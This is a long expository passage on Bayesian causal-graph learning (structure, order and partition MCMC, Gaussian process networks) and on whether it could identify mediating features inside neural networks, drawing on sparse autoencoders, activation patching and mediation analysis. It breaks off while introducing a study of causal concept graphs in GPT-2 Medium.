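# Bayesian causal-graph learning over the internal features of neural networks

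## What would it mean for an internal feature to mediate a network's behaviour?

Bayesian causal-graph learning is a statistical method for working out which variables in a system cause which others. Using measurements of the variables, it samples many candidate graphs in proportion to their posterior probability, which is how probable each graph is given the data and the investigator's prior assumptions. It then averages over the sample to predict an intervention's effects. Each candidate is a directed acyclic graph (DAG), in which arrows run from causes to effects and no path of arrows leads back to its start. Statisticians built the method for biology and medicine, where the variables might be protein levels or symptoms and where experiments are slow, expensive or unethical.

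A neural network also has many variables inside it. These are its activations, the thousands or millions of intermediate results it computes when turning an input into an output. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of why we would want to know which of them matter. When a language model refuses a request, the refusal may have passed through an internal representation of toxicity, or through a superficial correlate such as the mention of a demographic group. We should expect the model to behave sensibly on new requests only in the first case. A mediator is a variable through which an input's effect on the output passes. We need to define the variables and what "passes through" means before asking whether a method made for cells and patients can find mediators in a network.

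### From a prompt to a feature

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits its prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector of numbers, the embedding. A stack of layers then changes that vector by addition. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the work of one layer in a single line, which in slightly simplified notation is

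h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + A(ℓ) + F(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the vector at one token position after layer ℓ. A(ℓ) comes from the attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions, and F(ℓ) comes from the feed-forward block, which works on one position at a time. h(ℓ) is therefore the embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Whatever one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

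After the last layer, the model rescales the stream and multiplies it by a matrix to produce one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) shows that because the final stream is a sum, the logits are too, with one term for each attention head and feed-forward block. This holds only if we treat the scale factor in the last normalisation as a constant, though it varies between prompts. Each term gives a component's direct contribution to the output, but leaves out the effect the component has by changing the input of later layers.

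Single coordinates of the residual stream are a poor choice of variables for a causal graph. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the stream, and every matrix that interacts with it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so the coordinate axes are arbitrary. Neurons inside the feed-forward blocks are better candidates, because a nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. But a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that networks represent more features than they have neurons by letting the features' directions overlap.

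The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is the standard tool for pulling such directions apart. It is a small second network, which researchers train to rewrite an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, give the usual equations, here with shorter symbols:

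f = σ(E x + b)  (encoder)

x̂ = D f + c  (decoder)

The function σ sets most entries of f to zero. Each column of D is a direction, and the matching entry of f, a single number at each token position, is the activation of one feature. Training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the number or size of the non-zero entries of f. He and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features for Qwen3-1.7B, aiming to have 80 or 160 features active at a time. For GPT-2, *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) uses SAEs with 32,000 features on a 768-dimensional stream, which is more than 40 features per dimension.

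The rewriting is never perfect. It leaves a reconstruction error e, so x = x̂ + e. Published figures can make e look negligible when it is not. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B that explain 99.96% of the variance in the activations, but nearly all of that variance lies along one direction dominated by a few enormous activation values. Outside that direction, the same SAEs left 33% of the variance unexplained, the highest figure in a range of 12% to 33% across the models compared. Later layers receive the error along with the features, so a causal account that lists only the features is incomplete. One way to handle this is to edit the original vector instead of the reconstruction. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* removes a feature by subtracting its activation times its direction from x, which leaves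 e unchanged.

An SAE is trained only on activations, and its training objective does not measure how a feature affects the network's output. Mueller and colleagues therefore class SAEs as a correlational method. A feature may be active at every mention of a nurse and still have no effect on the network's prediction of the next word.

### The forward pass as a structural causal model

A claim that a feature makes a difference requires a causal model. A structural causal model has one equation per variable, which expresses that variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. In a model of a cell, the noise terms represent everything the biologist did not measure.

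A network's forward pass, one run from prompt to output, already has this form. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write it as a recursion in which the activations at layer 0 are the input and those at each later layer are a fixed function of the layer before. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, explicitly describe it as a causal model. The prompt is the only exogenous variable, meaning the only one whose value comes from outside the model, and every activation is endogenous, a deterministic function of what precedes it. There is no noise, so the same prompt gives the same activations on every run, apart from rounding. Chance enters only when software draws the next token from the output probabilities. All the variation in a data set of activations therefore comes from variation among the prompts.

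Each SAE feature adds one equation to this model. The encoder gives the feature's activation as a function of the residual stream, and the stream is the sum of the features' contributions, a constant and the error. Together, the features and errors of one layer, taken over all token positions, determine everything the network computes afterwards. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) observe in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that, in the graph of the whole network, the input is an ancestor of every node and the output is a descendant of every node.

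An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x. The other equations stay the same, so X loses its usual causes but keeps its effects. This differs from observing that X equals x. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an activation that accurately predicts refusal. A concept in an earlier layer might cause both the activation and the refusal, in which case setting the activation by hand would not affect the refusal. Observation alone cannot distinguish this case from one in which the activation causes the refusal.

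### Direct and indirect effects

Mediation analysis divides the effect of a cause into a part that passes through a chosen variable and a part that does not. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; originally 2001) uses the example of a drug that gives patients a headache. They take aspirin for the headache, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The aim is to determine how much of the patients' recovery is due to the drug itself and how much is due to the aspirin.

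For a network, let x be a prompt, x′ a changed version of it, Z the activation of a feature and Y some measure of the output. Write Z(x) for the feature's value when the prompt is x, and Y(x, Z(x′)) for the output when the prompt is x but an intervention has set the feature to the value it takes on x′. Then

total effect: TE = Y(x′) − Y(x)

natural direct effect: NDE = Y(x′, Z(x)) − Y(x)

natural indirect effect: NIE = Y(x, Z(x′)) − Y(x)

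For a set of prompts, one averages each quantity over the set. To measure the direct effect, one changes the prompt and holds the feature at its old value. To measure the indirect effect, one keeps the old prompt and sets the feature to the value it would have under the new prompt. These effects are called "natural" because they use values that the system produces by itself, rather than one level that the experimenter picks for every case. Pearl gives the example of a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect of the drug on him is zero, because aspirin is held at its untreated level, which is none. If he had to take aspirin in both conditions, the drug would have a direct effect.

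Vig and colleagues, for example, compare the prompts "The nurse said that" and "The man said that". Their model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4% after the nurse prompt, and 31.5% and 2.4% after the man prompt. Let Y be the logit of "he" minus the logit of "she", which equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Y is about −2.0 for the nurse and 2.6 for the man, so the total effect of changing "nurse" to "man" is 4.6.

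The remaining numbers are invented. Suppose a feature has activation 0 on the nurse prompt and 4 on the man prompt, and suppose that, with u = 0 for nurse and u = 1 for man, the rest of the network amounts to

Y = −2.0 + 1.6u + 0.5Z + 0.25uZ

Four runs cover all the combinations:

| Prompt | Feature activation | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | 0, its own value | −2.0 |
| man | 4, its own value | 2.6 |
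| nurse | 4, taken from the man prompt | 0.0 |
| man | 0, taken from the nurse prompt | −0.4 |

The indirect effect is 0.0 − (−2.0) = 2.0 and the direct effect is −0.4 − (−2.0) = 1.6. They add up to 3.6, which is 1.0 short of the total effect. The missing 1.0 comes from the last term of the equation, where prompt and feature amplify each other. Pearl proves that the total effect always equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change, from x′ back to x. Here that reverse effect is 0.0 − 2.6 = −2.6, so the total effect is 2.0 − (−2.6) = 4.6. The direct and indirect effects are guaranteed to add up to the total in linear models, but not in transformers, which are nonlinear.

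The share of the effect that the feature carries depends on which run we start from. Setting the feature to its man-run value in the nurse run raises Y by 2.0, which is 43% of the total effect of 4.6. Setting it to its nurse-run value in the man run lowers Y by 3.0, or 65%. Both answers are legitimate. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) calls the first the pure indirect effect and the second the total indirect effect, but it then uses "natural indirect effect" for the total one, while Pearl and Vig and colleagues use that name for the pure one. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) applies the total version to language models, also calling it the "natural indirect effect". Two papers can therefore correctly report different numbers for the same neuron under the same name.

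Under these definitions, a feature mediates a behaviour when its indirect effect is not zero. Mediation comes in degrees and always depends on the change of prompt and the measure of the output, so the claim that a feature "mediates refusal" is incomplete without both.

### Activation patching

The indirect effect is hard to measure in patients. It would require withholding the drug from a person while giving him the aspirin he would have taken had he received the drug, and nobody can observe the same person both treated and untreated. Pearl devotes much of his paper to the assumptions that still allow an estimate. Measuring the effect in a network takes three forward passes. The first runs the changed prompt and stores the feature's activation. The second runs the original prompt and records the output. The third runs the original prompt again but overwrites the feature's activation with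 the stored value and lets the later layers compute as usual. The NIE is the difference between the outputs of the second and third passes.

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes activation patching as substituting part of a network's activity during a run. The part can be a whole layer, an attention head or one neuron. To patch an SAE feature, one multiplies the change in its activation by its direction and adds the result to the residual stream. A further difficulty is that the patched state may be one the network never reaches on natural inputs.

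Researchers had forced individual neurons on and off before 2020, but Mueller and colleagues credit Vig and colleagues with popularising this kind of causal analysis and basing it on Pearl's definitions. Vig and colleagues patched neurons in several sizes of GPT-2, using 2,873 prompts made by combining 17 sentence templates with 169 professions. They patched attention heads using other sentences, in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. In the small GPT-2, patching 10 of the 144 heads matched the effect of patching all of them. Patching about 4% of the neurons matched the effect of patching all the neurons.

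Vig and colleagues also found that the effects of individual neurons do not sum to their joint effect. In the small GPT-2, the neurons' indirect effects, measured one at a time, sum to 4.0, while patching all the neurons at once gives 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons act in synergy, but some of the gap probably comes from the scale of measurement, which is the proportional change in the ratio of two probabilities. Shifts that add in the logits multiply on that scale. This is a good reason to prefer the logit difference as the outcome, though the network is still nonlinear.

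Researchers now use the same operation on much larger models, and have found clear mediators there. Ahmad and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct pairs of true and false statements that differ in one attribute, and swapped one neuron's activation between the members of each pair. The model's margin in favour of the correct verdict, summed over the two kinds of statement, fell from 7.78 to 3.67, so that neuron accounted for 53% of the margin. In three other models, a pair of neurons accounted for 54% to 57%.

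### What a graph needs

A feature's indirect effect combines its downstream effects along every path. It does not show which other features passed the signal to it or which ones carry the signal onward. Identifying those features requires arrows between features, and any method that infers arrows from data must make assumptions about how the data were generated.

Acyclicity is the assumption that no variable causes itself through any chain of arrows. Under the Markov condition, each variable is independent, given its direct causes, of the other variables it does not affect. Faithfulness is the converse condition that every independence in the data follows from the graph's structure rather than from effects that happen to cancel. Causal sufficiency means that the data set includes every common cause of any two variables in it.

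Even when all four hold, observational data can fit several graphs equally well. The graphs A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C each imply only that A and C are independent given B. Graphs that imply the same independencies are called Markov equivalent, and no test of independence can distinguish them. The graph A → B ← C is not equivalent to these three, because in it A and C are independent but become dependent given B.

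Interpretability researchers also call a circuit, a part of the network thought to perform some task, "faithful" if it reproduces the whole network's behaviour on that task. Circuit fidelity is a clearer name for this property, because "faithfulness" is also the name of the statistical assumption. Neither property implies the other. If feature A raises feature B directly and lowers it by the same amount through a third feature C, A and B may show no dependence across prompts. This violates faithfulness, but a circuit made of all three features still reproduces the network exactly.

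A biologist has little choice but to make assumptions of this kind, because she does not know the wiring of the cell and can disturb only a few of its parts at a time. Someone who studies a neural network has access to every weight and can set any activation to any value. Vig and colleagues note that the same prompt can be run through the network again under any intervention, which removes the basic obstacle of causal inference, that one never sees the same unit under two different treatments. Pearl shows that the effect along a particular chain of arrows can be impossible to recover from observational data, even in a well-behaved acyclic model. In a network, one can measure that effect with a few more forward passes. Mueller and colleagues say that one can treat a network's computation graph as its full causal graph.

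They add that the full graph is too large to read. The GPT-2 SAEs described above have nearly 400,000 features across 12 layers at every token position, which gives around 70 billion pairs in which one feature is in an earlier layer than the other. A patching experiment also answers the question only for the prompts it used, and Joshi and colleagues argue that generalizing the answer to other inputs requires a structural model. These are reasons to want a smaller graph, but they don't yet justify inferring one statistically from correlations among activations when the full mechanism is on disk and every variable in it can be set directly.

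## How does Bayesian causal-graph learning work?

The method starts from a table of measurements with one row per sample, such as a cell, a patient or a prompt, and one column per variable. Bayes' rule then gives every possible DAG G a posterior probability:

P(G | data) ∝ P(data | G) × P(G)

P(G) is the prior, the probability that the investigator assigns to the graph before seeing the measurements. P(data | G), the marginal likelihood, is the probability of the measurements if G is the true graph, averaged over all the strengths and shapes its arrows could have. Turning the right-hand side into a probability requires dividing it by its sum over all DAGs, and there are usually too many to add up. *A survey of Bayesian Network structure learning* (Kitson, Constantinou and colleagues, 2021) lists 543 DAGs on four variables, 29,281 on five and about 790 billion on eight.

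Searching for the single most probable graph is often misleading, as Friedman and Koller (2013) explain in *Being Bayesian about Network Structure*. Biologists, for example, can measure thousands of genes at once but may have only a few hundred samples, so many quite different graphs fit about equally well, and choosing one is arbitrary. Nearly all the well-fitting graphs may still share some properties, such as an arrow between two strongly dependent genes. Friedman and Koller therefore define the probability of an arrow as the total posterior probability of all the graphs that contain it.

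### The prior and the score

A uniform prior over DAGs puts almost all its weight on dense graphs, because there are so many more of them, as Nikzad, Zhilkin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scaling Up Bayesian DAG Sampling*. Their sparse prior divides a graph's probability by n for each arrow, where n is the number of variables, so that each variable has roughly one parent on average. *BCDAG* (Castelletti and Mascaro, 2022), a software package for linear Gaussian data, lets the user choose the prior probability π that an arrow joins any given pair of variables. A graph that joins k of the m possible pairs then has a prior proportional to π^k (1 − π)^(m−k). The choice of prior usually matters most when data are scarce, because the marginal likelihood has more influence on the result as samples accumulate.

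The marginal likelihood would be hopeless to compute if every graph needed a fresh calculation. Under the Markov condition, however, the joint distribution is a product with one factor for each variable given its parents. If the prior splits up in the same way, and the parameters of different variables are independent a priori, so does the posterior:

P(G | data) ∝ S(X₁, Pa₁) × S(X₂, Pa₂) × … × S(Xₙ, Paₙ)

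Paᵢ is the set of parents of Xᵢ in G. Each local score S depends only on one variable and its parents, so a computer can store the score and reuse it for every graph in which that variable has those parents. S has an exact formula for discrete variables and for linear relations with Gaussian noise.

The local score also penalizes unnecessary arrows. An extra parent lets the model fit more patterns, but it also spreads the model's probability over more possible data sets. The score rises only if the new parent improves the prediction of the variable enough to offset this.

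### Walking from graph to graph

MCMC avoids the impossible sum by walking at random from one graph to another. Kuipers and Moffa (2015), in *Partition MCMC for Inference on Acyclic Digraphs*, describe the oldest version, structure MCMC. From the current graph G, the algorithm proposes a graph G′ that differs by one arrow, which it adds, deletes or reverses, and it rules out changes that would create a cycle. It then moves to G′ with probability

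α = min{1, [P(G′ | data) × N(G)] / [P(G | data) × N(G′)]}

and otherwise stays at G. N(G) is the number of DAGs one step away from G, and it corrects for the fact that some graphs have more neighbours than others. The rule uses only the ratio of two posterior probabilities, so the sum over all DAGs cancels. If G and G′ have equally many neighbours, the algorithm always accepts a more probable graph, and accepts one that is a third as probable one time in three. In the long run, the walk visits each graph in proportion to its posterior probability. After discarding an initial stretch that depends on the starting point, one can estimate the probability of an arrow as the share of visited graphs that contain it.

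Each step takes little computation, since adding or deleting an arrow changes one local score and reversing an arrow changes two. A deletion followed by an addition can also reverse an arrow, but the walk rarely completes both steps because the graph in between lacks an arrow that the data may strongly support. Kuipers and Moffa simulated 100 observations of five variables and ran the algorithm for 50,000 steps. The walk stayed near the best score with reversals but never came close to it without them.

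On larger problems, structure MCMC gets stuck even with reversals. Kuipers and Moffa ran it for a million steps on 14 variables describing housing in Boston, and runs with different random seeds settled on graphs of different probability, some far less probable than the best. Friedman and Koller found the same with data simulated from Alarm, a benchmark network of 37 variables. With 1,000 simulated samples, some runs visited graphs at least 2¹⁰⁰ times less probable than those in other runs. Some relations between variables had a probability near 1 in one run and near 0 in another, so estimates from a single run could be badly wrong.

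### Orders and partitions

Friedman and Koller's remedy is to walk over orderings of the variables instead of graphs. Given an ordering, a variable may have parents only among those that come before it. No cycle can then arise, so the parents of one variable put no restriction on the parents of another. This turns the sum over all the graphs that fit an ordering ≺ into a product of small sums:

P(data | ≺) ∝ ∏ᵢ Σ S(Xᵢ, U)

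The sum for Xᵢ runs over every set U of earlier variables, usually with a cap on the size of U. If the investigator knows the ordering, this formula averages over the graphs exactly, without a random walk. In a neural network, the layers give part of the ordering. If she doesn't know the full ordering, the algorithm proposes a new one, for example by swapping two variables, and accepts or rejects it by the same rule as before. It can then draw graphs consistent with each ordering it visits.

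An ordering of 14 variables is consistent with 2⁹¹ graphs if the number of parents is not capped, and its probability is a sum over those graphs. Changing one arrow can make a graph much less probable, but swapping two variables in an ordering replaces only part of the sum, and most orderings include at least one graph that fits tolerably well. Probability therefore changes less sharply between steps, and the sampler moves through the space more easily. With 500 samples from Alarm, order MCMC reached a stable level within 10,000 steps, while different runs of structure MCMC were still in very different regions after 500,000. Each step over orderings took about ten times as long as a step over graphs, but order MCMC also performed better at equal computing time.

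With only 100 samples, both methods converged. More data made structure MCMC worse, because each additional sample magnifies the difference in probability between neighbouring graphs. Researchers can collect a neural network's activations on millions of prompts. A larger sample reduces the uncertainty about the graph but makes the posterior harder to explore. *Partial Order MCMC for Structure Discovery in Bayesian Networks* (2012) warns that order MCMC can still get trapped in regions of locally high probability.

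Order MCMC is also biased towards graphs that fit more orderings of the variables. Two variables X and Y have two orderings. The graph X → Y fits one, Y → X fits the other, and the graph with no arrow fits both, so order MCMC counts the empty graph twice. With n variables, a chain through all of them fits one ordering, while a graph in which one variable is the sole parent of all the others fits (n − 1)!. Friedman and Koller defend this as a different prior, which favours graphs that assume less about the causal order. But a user who wants a different prior still gets the wrong posterior.

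Kuipers and Moffa remove the bias by using ordered partitions. Every DAG has at least one variable without parents, and all such variables form the first group. Once these are removed, the variables with no parents among those left form the second group, and so on until none remain. In one of their examples, variables 1, 3 and 5 form the first group, 4 the second and 2 the third. Every DAG gives exactly one sequence of groups, so partition MCMC counts no graph twice. Variables in the same group cannot be connected, and each variable after the first group needs at least one parent in the group just before its own. These rules restrict the arrows a little more than an ordering does, but the sum over graphs is still a product of small sums.

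The algorithm moves by splitting a group, merging two neighbouring groups or shifting variables between groups. Kuipers and Moffa ran it for 60,000 steps on the Boston data, far fewer than the million they had allowed structure MCMC. Three of the four runs they show ended at or near the best known score.

### Gaussian process networks

The exact formulas for continuous variables assume that every effect is a straight line. Giudice, Kuipers and Moffa (2023), in *A Bayesian Take on Gaussian Process Networks*, drop this assumption. In a Gaussian process network, each variable follows the structural equation

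Xᵢ = fᵢ(Paᵢ) + εᵢ,  εᵢ ~ N(0, σᵢ²)

where fᵢ is an unknown smooth function and the noise εᵢ is independent of the parents. The prior for fᵢ is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions under which the function's values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A kernel k gives the covariance between the values at two inputs. Giudice and colleagues mostly use a sum with one term per parent:

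k(z, z′) = Σⱼ exp(−(zⱼ − z′ⱼ)² / 2θⱼ²)

Parent j should then contribute similarly to two samples in which it has similar values, and the length scale θⱼ determines how quickly this similarity fades as those values move apart. A large θⱼ makes the function nearly straight over the range of the data, and a small one lets it bend often.

For fixed θ and σ, the marginal likelihood has an exact formula, because averaging a Gaussian process plus Gaussian noise over all functions gives another Gaussian. Let y be the list of a variable's N measured values, centred at zero, and let K be the N × N matrix of kernel values for all pairs of samples. Then

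log p(y) = −½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y − ½ log |K + σ²I| − (N/2) log 2π

The first term penalises a poor fit. The second penalises flexibility, since a model that allows many different curves has a large determinant. Together they score curved relationships, as the closed-form scores do for linear ones.

The length scales θ and the noise level σ are also unknown. Using only their best-fitting values would make the score overconfident, so Giudice and colleagues also average over them. This average has no exact formula. Bridge sampling, a simulation method that combines random draws from a simple distribution with draws from the posterior of θ and σ, can estimate it accurately, but it is too slow for the huge number of local scores computed during the walk. The Laplace approximation is much faster. It finds the most probable values of θ and σ and treats the posterior around them as Gaussian.

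Their solution is to use both in turn. MCMC first samples graphs G₁, …, G_M from the approximate posterior q, which uses the quick score. Bridge sampling then rescores only the graphs in the sample, and each receives an importance weight

wₘ = p(Gₘ | data) / q(Gₘ | data)

If the quick score made one graph twice as probable relative to another as it should have been, the weights halve that ratio. The normalising constants of p and q are unknown, but dividing by the sum of the weights cancels them. On four variables, where all 543 DAGs can be scored directly, weighting cut the distance from the exact posterior roughly tenfold. Without weighting, the estimate stayed far from it however many graphs the algorithm drew.

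Giudice and colleagues also tried the method on a standard biological data set, with measurements of 11 signalling molecules in 853 human immune cells. They checked the results against a network that biologists accept as the consensus. The Gaussian process version with partition MCMC found more correct arrows on average than the linear version (7.2 versus 4.3), but also more false ones (4.7 versus 3.2).

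Experimenters had tested two possible arrows by inhibiting the protein Erk, which affected Akt but had no significant effect on PKA. The Gaussian process version gave probability 1 to the arrow from Erk to Akt and 0.75 to the absence of an arrow from Erk to PKA. The linear version gave 0 and 1, respectively. When Giudice and colleagues added interactions between parents to the kernel, the probability of no arrow from Erk to PKA fell from 0.75 to 0. A reasonable change to the kernel can therefore reverse even a posterior probability of 0 or 1.

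### From graphs to effects

A posterior over graphs does not yet predict what happens when someone intervenes. Giudice, Kuipers and Moffa (2024), in *Bayesian Causal Inference with Gaussian Process Networks*, add this step. For each sampled graph, their algorithm simulates do(X = x) as follows:

1. It deletes all arrows into X and sets X to x.
2. It goes through the other variables in causal order, so that it reaches parents before their children.
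3. For each variable, it draws θ and σ from their posterior, draws a function f that is consistent with the data, evaluates f at the simulated values of the parents and adds noise.

In the graph X → M → Y, for instance, setting X to 2 gives a simulated value of M, which then gives a simulated value of Y. In X ← M → Y, or any other graph with no directed path from X to Y, the predicted mean of Y is the same whatever value X is set to.

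Let Vₘ be the mean of Y simulated with graph Gₘ. The overall estimate is the weighted average

E(Y | do(X = x)) ≈ Σ wₘVₘ / Σ wₘ

The weighted values also form a distribution, whose spread reflects the combined uncertainty about the graph, the curves and the noise. Repeating the calculation for a range of x gives a curve for the effect, with an uncertainty band around it.

The simulation becomes slow when there are many long paths between X and Y. The 2024 paper therefore offers a cheaper approximation that uses only Y, X and the parents of X. Any common cause that makes X and Y move together must influence X through one of X's parents, so holding the parents fixed removes the confounding:

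p(Y | do(X = x)) = ∫ p(Y | X = x, Pa_X) dP(Pa_X)

If Y is a parent of X, intervening on X has no effect on Y. Otherwise, the approximation fits a single regression that models Y as the sum of a smooth function of X, a smooth function of each parent of X, and noise, then takes the part due to X as the effect. All sampled graphs that give X the same parents share one regression. *Bayesian estimation of causal effects from observational categorical data* (Kvisgaaard and Pensar, 2025) adjusts for parents in a similar way and describes another advantage. One misdirected arrow can break the path from X to Y in a sampled graph, and a full simulation would then return an effect of zero, but adjustment still gives a consistent estimate if the graph has the right parents for X.

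One drawback is that a single additive regression has to approximate a whole chain of curves. The approximation also fails for interventions on several variables at once, where a valid set of variables to adjust for may not exist.

Giudice and colleagues tested both versions on simulated data, first with five variables and 50 samples. When they supplied the true graph, the estimated curves followed the true effects fairly closely. When the algorithm had to learn the graph, the bands around the estimated curves became much wider, and the true curves stayed roughly within the 80% bands.

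The second test used 100 samples of four variables, few enough variables to enumerate every DAG and compute the posterior of one effect almost exactly. The full simulation came closer to this posterior as the number of sampled graphs grew. The approximation ran about 3.5 times faster but stopped improving before it matched the posterior. Its distribution was too narrow, so it understated the uncertainty. This test checks only the computation, since it compares the algorithm with the posterior under the model's own assumptions. The data were simulated to meet those assumptions, with smooth functions, additive Gaussian noise and no hidden causes.

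Giudice and colleagues applied the method to real data on 13 genes of the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana*, using 118 observations and 800 sampled DAGs. They predicted the effect of setting the expression of one gene, HDR, on each of the others, and then did the same for a gene called MECPS. The estimated effect of HDR on MECPS ranged from positive to zero depending on the level of HDR, while a linear model averaged these effects into a single number with a narrower distribution. Many of the uncertainty bands were wide. The predictions were compared only with those of the linear model. Nobody tested them by setting the expression of either gene in an experiment, so the study shows that the method runs on real data but not that its causal predictions are accurate. Giudice and colleagues present the disagreements between the two models as candidates for future experiments.

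### When two graphs fit equally well

Averaging over graphs can give a misleading number even when every step of the computation works. Suppose that X has variance 1 and causes Y through

Y = bX + ε,  with b = 0.8 and Var(ε) = 0.36

Y then also has variance 1, and its correlation with X is 0.8. Suppose instead that Y has variance 1 and causes X through X = 0.8Y + ε′, with Var(ε′) = 0.36. This gives the same two variances and the same correlation, and therefore the same joint Gaussian distribution. No sample of X and Y, however large, can favour one model over the other. The standard scores are equal for the two models, and Castelletti and Mascaro choose their priors so that Markov equivalent Gaussian DAGs always have the same marginal likelihood.

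The two variables allow three graphs. With 100 samples and a uniform prior, they come out as follows:

| Graph | Posterior probability | Effect on Y of raising X by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X → Y | ½ | about 0.8 |
| Y → X | ½ | 0 |
| no arrow | about 10⁻²¹ | 0 |

The posterior for the effect of X on Y has one peak at b = 0.8, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, and another at exactly 0. Its mean is 0.4, which is unlikely under every graph. The data imply that the effect is either strong or absent, but a reader who saw only the mean would conclude that it is moderate. Ranking candidate causes by mean effect would put X level with a variable whose effect is known to be 0.4.

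A million samples would make the peak at 0.8 extremely narrow but leave both probabilities at one half. More generally, according to Kvisgaard and Pensar, the posterior divides its weight equally among the DAGs in the true equivalence class as data accumulate, so the distribution of an effect can keep several peaks however large the sample.

The weights can also shift without any new evidence about the direction of the arrow. Suppose we measure a third variable Z that depends on Y and is independent of X given Y. Three Markov equivalent graphs then fit equally well, and X causes Y in only one of them, the chain X → Y → Z. The probability of X → Y falls from one half to one third, and the mean effect falls from 0.4 to about 0.27, although Z carries no information about which of X and Y is the cause. These fractions come from giving every DAG equal prior probability, so the prior matters however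 much data there is.

A nonlinear relationship can break the tie between X → Y and Y → X. Suppose that Y = X² plus a little Gaussian noise. In the direction X → Y, a smooth function with constant Gaussian noise fits well. In the direction Y → X, it fits badly: when Y is 4, X is near 2 or −2, but when Y is close to 0, so is X. A single function of Y with noise of constant size cannot produce this pattern, so the marginal likelihood of Y → X is lower. According to a result cited in the 2023 paper by Giudice and colleagues, the direction can be identified under additive Gaussian noise unless the function is linear, so the curve does not have to double back as X² does.

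They measured how much nonlinearity this takes by comparing the scores of a true five-variable chain and its reverse, using 100 observations. When the relations were linear, the two scores were equal on average. With moderate nonlinearity, the true graph scored higher in more than 90% of 100 simulations.

The model can choose between the two graphs from the data only because it assumes that noise is additive, Gaussian and the same size everywhere, as it was in the simulations. If the noise in a real system grows with the level of the cause, the score could favour the wrong direction, and more data would only increase that direction's probability. Experiments are safer, since changing X and watching Y distinguishes the two graphs directly.

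### From 13 genes to thousands of features

The smaller SAE dictionary that He and colleagues trained has about 16,000 features at a single layer. A causal graph over those features has about 256 million possible arrows, compared with 156 for a graph over thirteen genes.

Exact methods work only for small networks. Nikzad and colleagues put their limit at about 20 variables, and Kvisgaaard and Pensar report about 25 for an algorithm that computes only the probabilities of parent sets. MCMC can handle more variables, but it rejects more of its proposed changes as the number of variables grows. In Nikzad and colleagues' tests, the standard algorithm, which changes one arrow at a time, accepted one proposal in 200 on a network of 37 variables and about one in 6,000 on a network of 441. They found a way to skip the rejected proposals, which made the algorithm nearly 200 times faster on the largest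 network and made runs of trillions of steps feasible. The tests used discrete variables with an exact formula for the score, and they compared speed, but a faster algorithm can still get stuck in one region of the space of graphs.

A Gaussian process network requires much more computation, because each evaluation of its likelihood involves an N × N matrix, where N is the number of samples, and the time this takes usually grows with the cube of N. The number of local scores also grows quickly with the number of variables. If each variable may have at most two parents, 13 genes require about 1,000 local scores and 16,000 features require about two trillion. At a thousandth of a second per score, which is optimistic, one processor would need 65 years to compute the two trillion.

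In practice, nobody computes them all. Friedman and Koller allowed each variable in Alarm only 20 candidate parents, chosen beforehand by scoring arrows one at a time. The sampler that Giudice and colleagues use starts with quick independence tests, searches among the remaining arrows, and then widens the search to recover some that the tests missed. Kuipers and Moffa estimate that 20 variables with no limit on parents take about as much computation as 100 variables with at most two or three parents each. Both numbers are well below 16,000. To use the method on a network's features, an investigator therefore has to pick a few dozen before the inference starts, and any feature she leaves out may be a common cause of two that she kept.

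## What happened when causal graphs were learned over internal features?

As of 6 December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study that samples a posterior over causal graphs on a network's internal features. The researchers who have learned causal graphs inside language models used quicker methods, which return a single graph without probabilities. Statisticians are still improving the samplers. For example, *Generalizing Metropolis-Hastings for DAG Sampling* (October 2026) presents new MCMC algorithms.

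Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) use similar terminology in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, calling part of their method "MCMC-inspired", but their random walk moves through texts. A language model rewrites a patient's description to change one concept, such as sensitivity to light, and the algorithm keeps the new text if the model then reports the intended change. The variables are concepts that the model reports when prompted, rather than activations.

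Two other studies from 2026 did learn graphs over activations. In one, the arrows connect features within a single layer, and in the other, they run from earlier layers to later ones. Both are relevant to the Bayesian method because it would start from the same kind of table of activations.

### Causal Concept Graphs

In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) studied which features interact when a model works through a reasoning question. They used GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and a residual stream of 1,024 dimensions, and 300 questions from each of three data sets: ARC-Challenge (school science), StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions with unstated steps) and LogiQA (logic problems). For each question, they recorded the residual stream at layer 12 and averaged it over the tokens to get a single vector.

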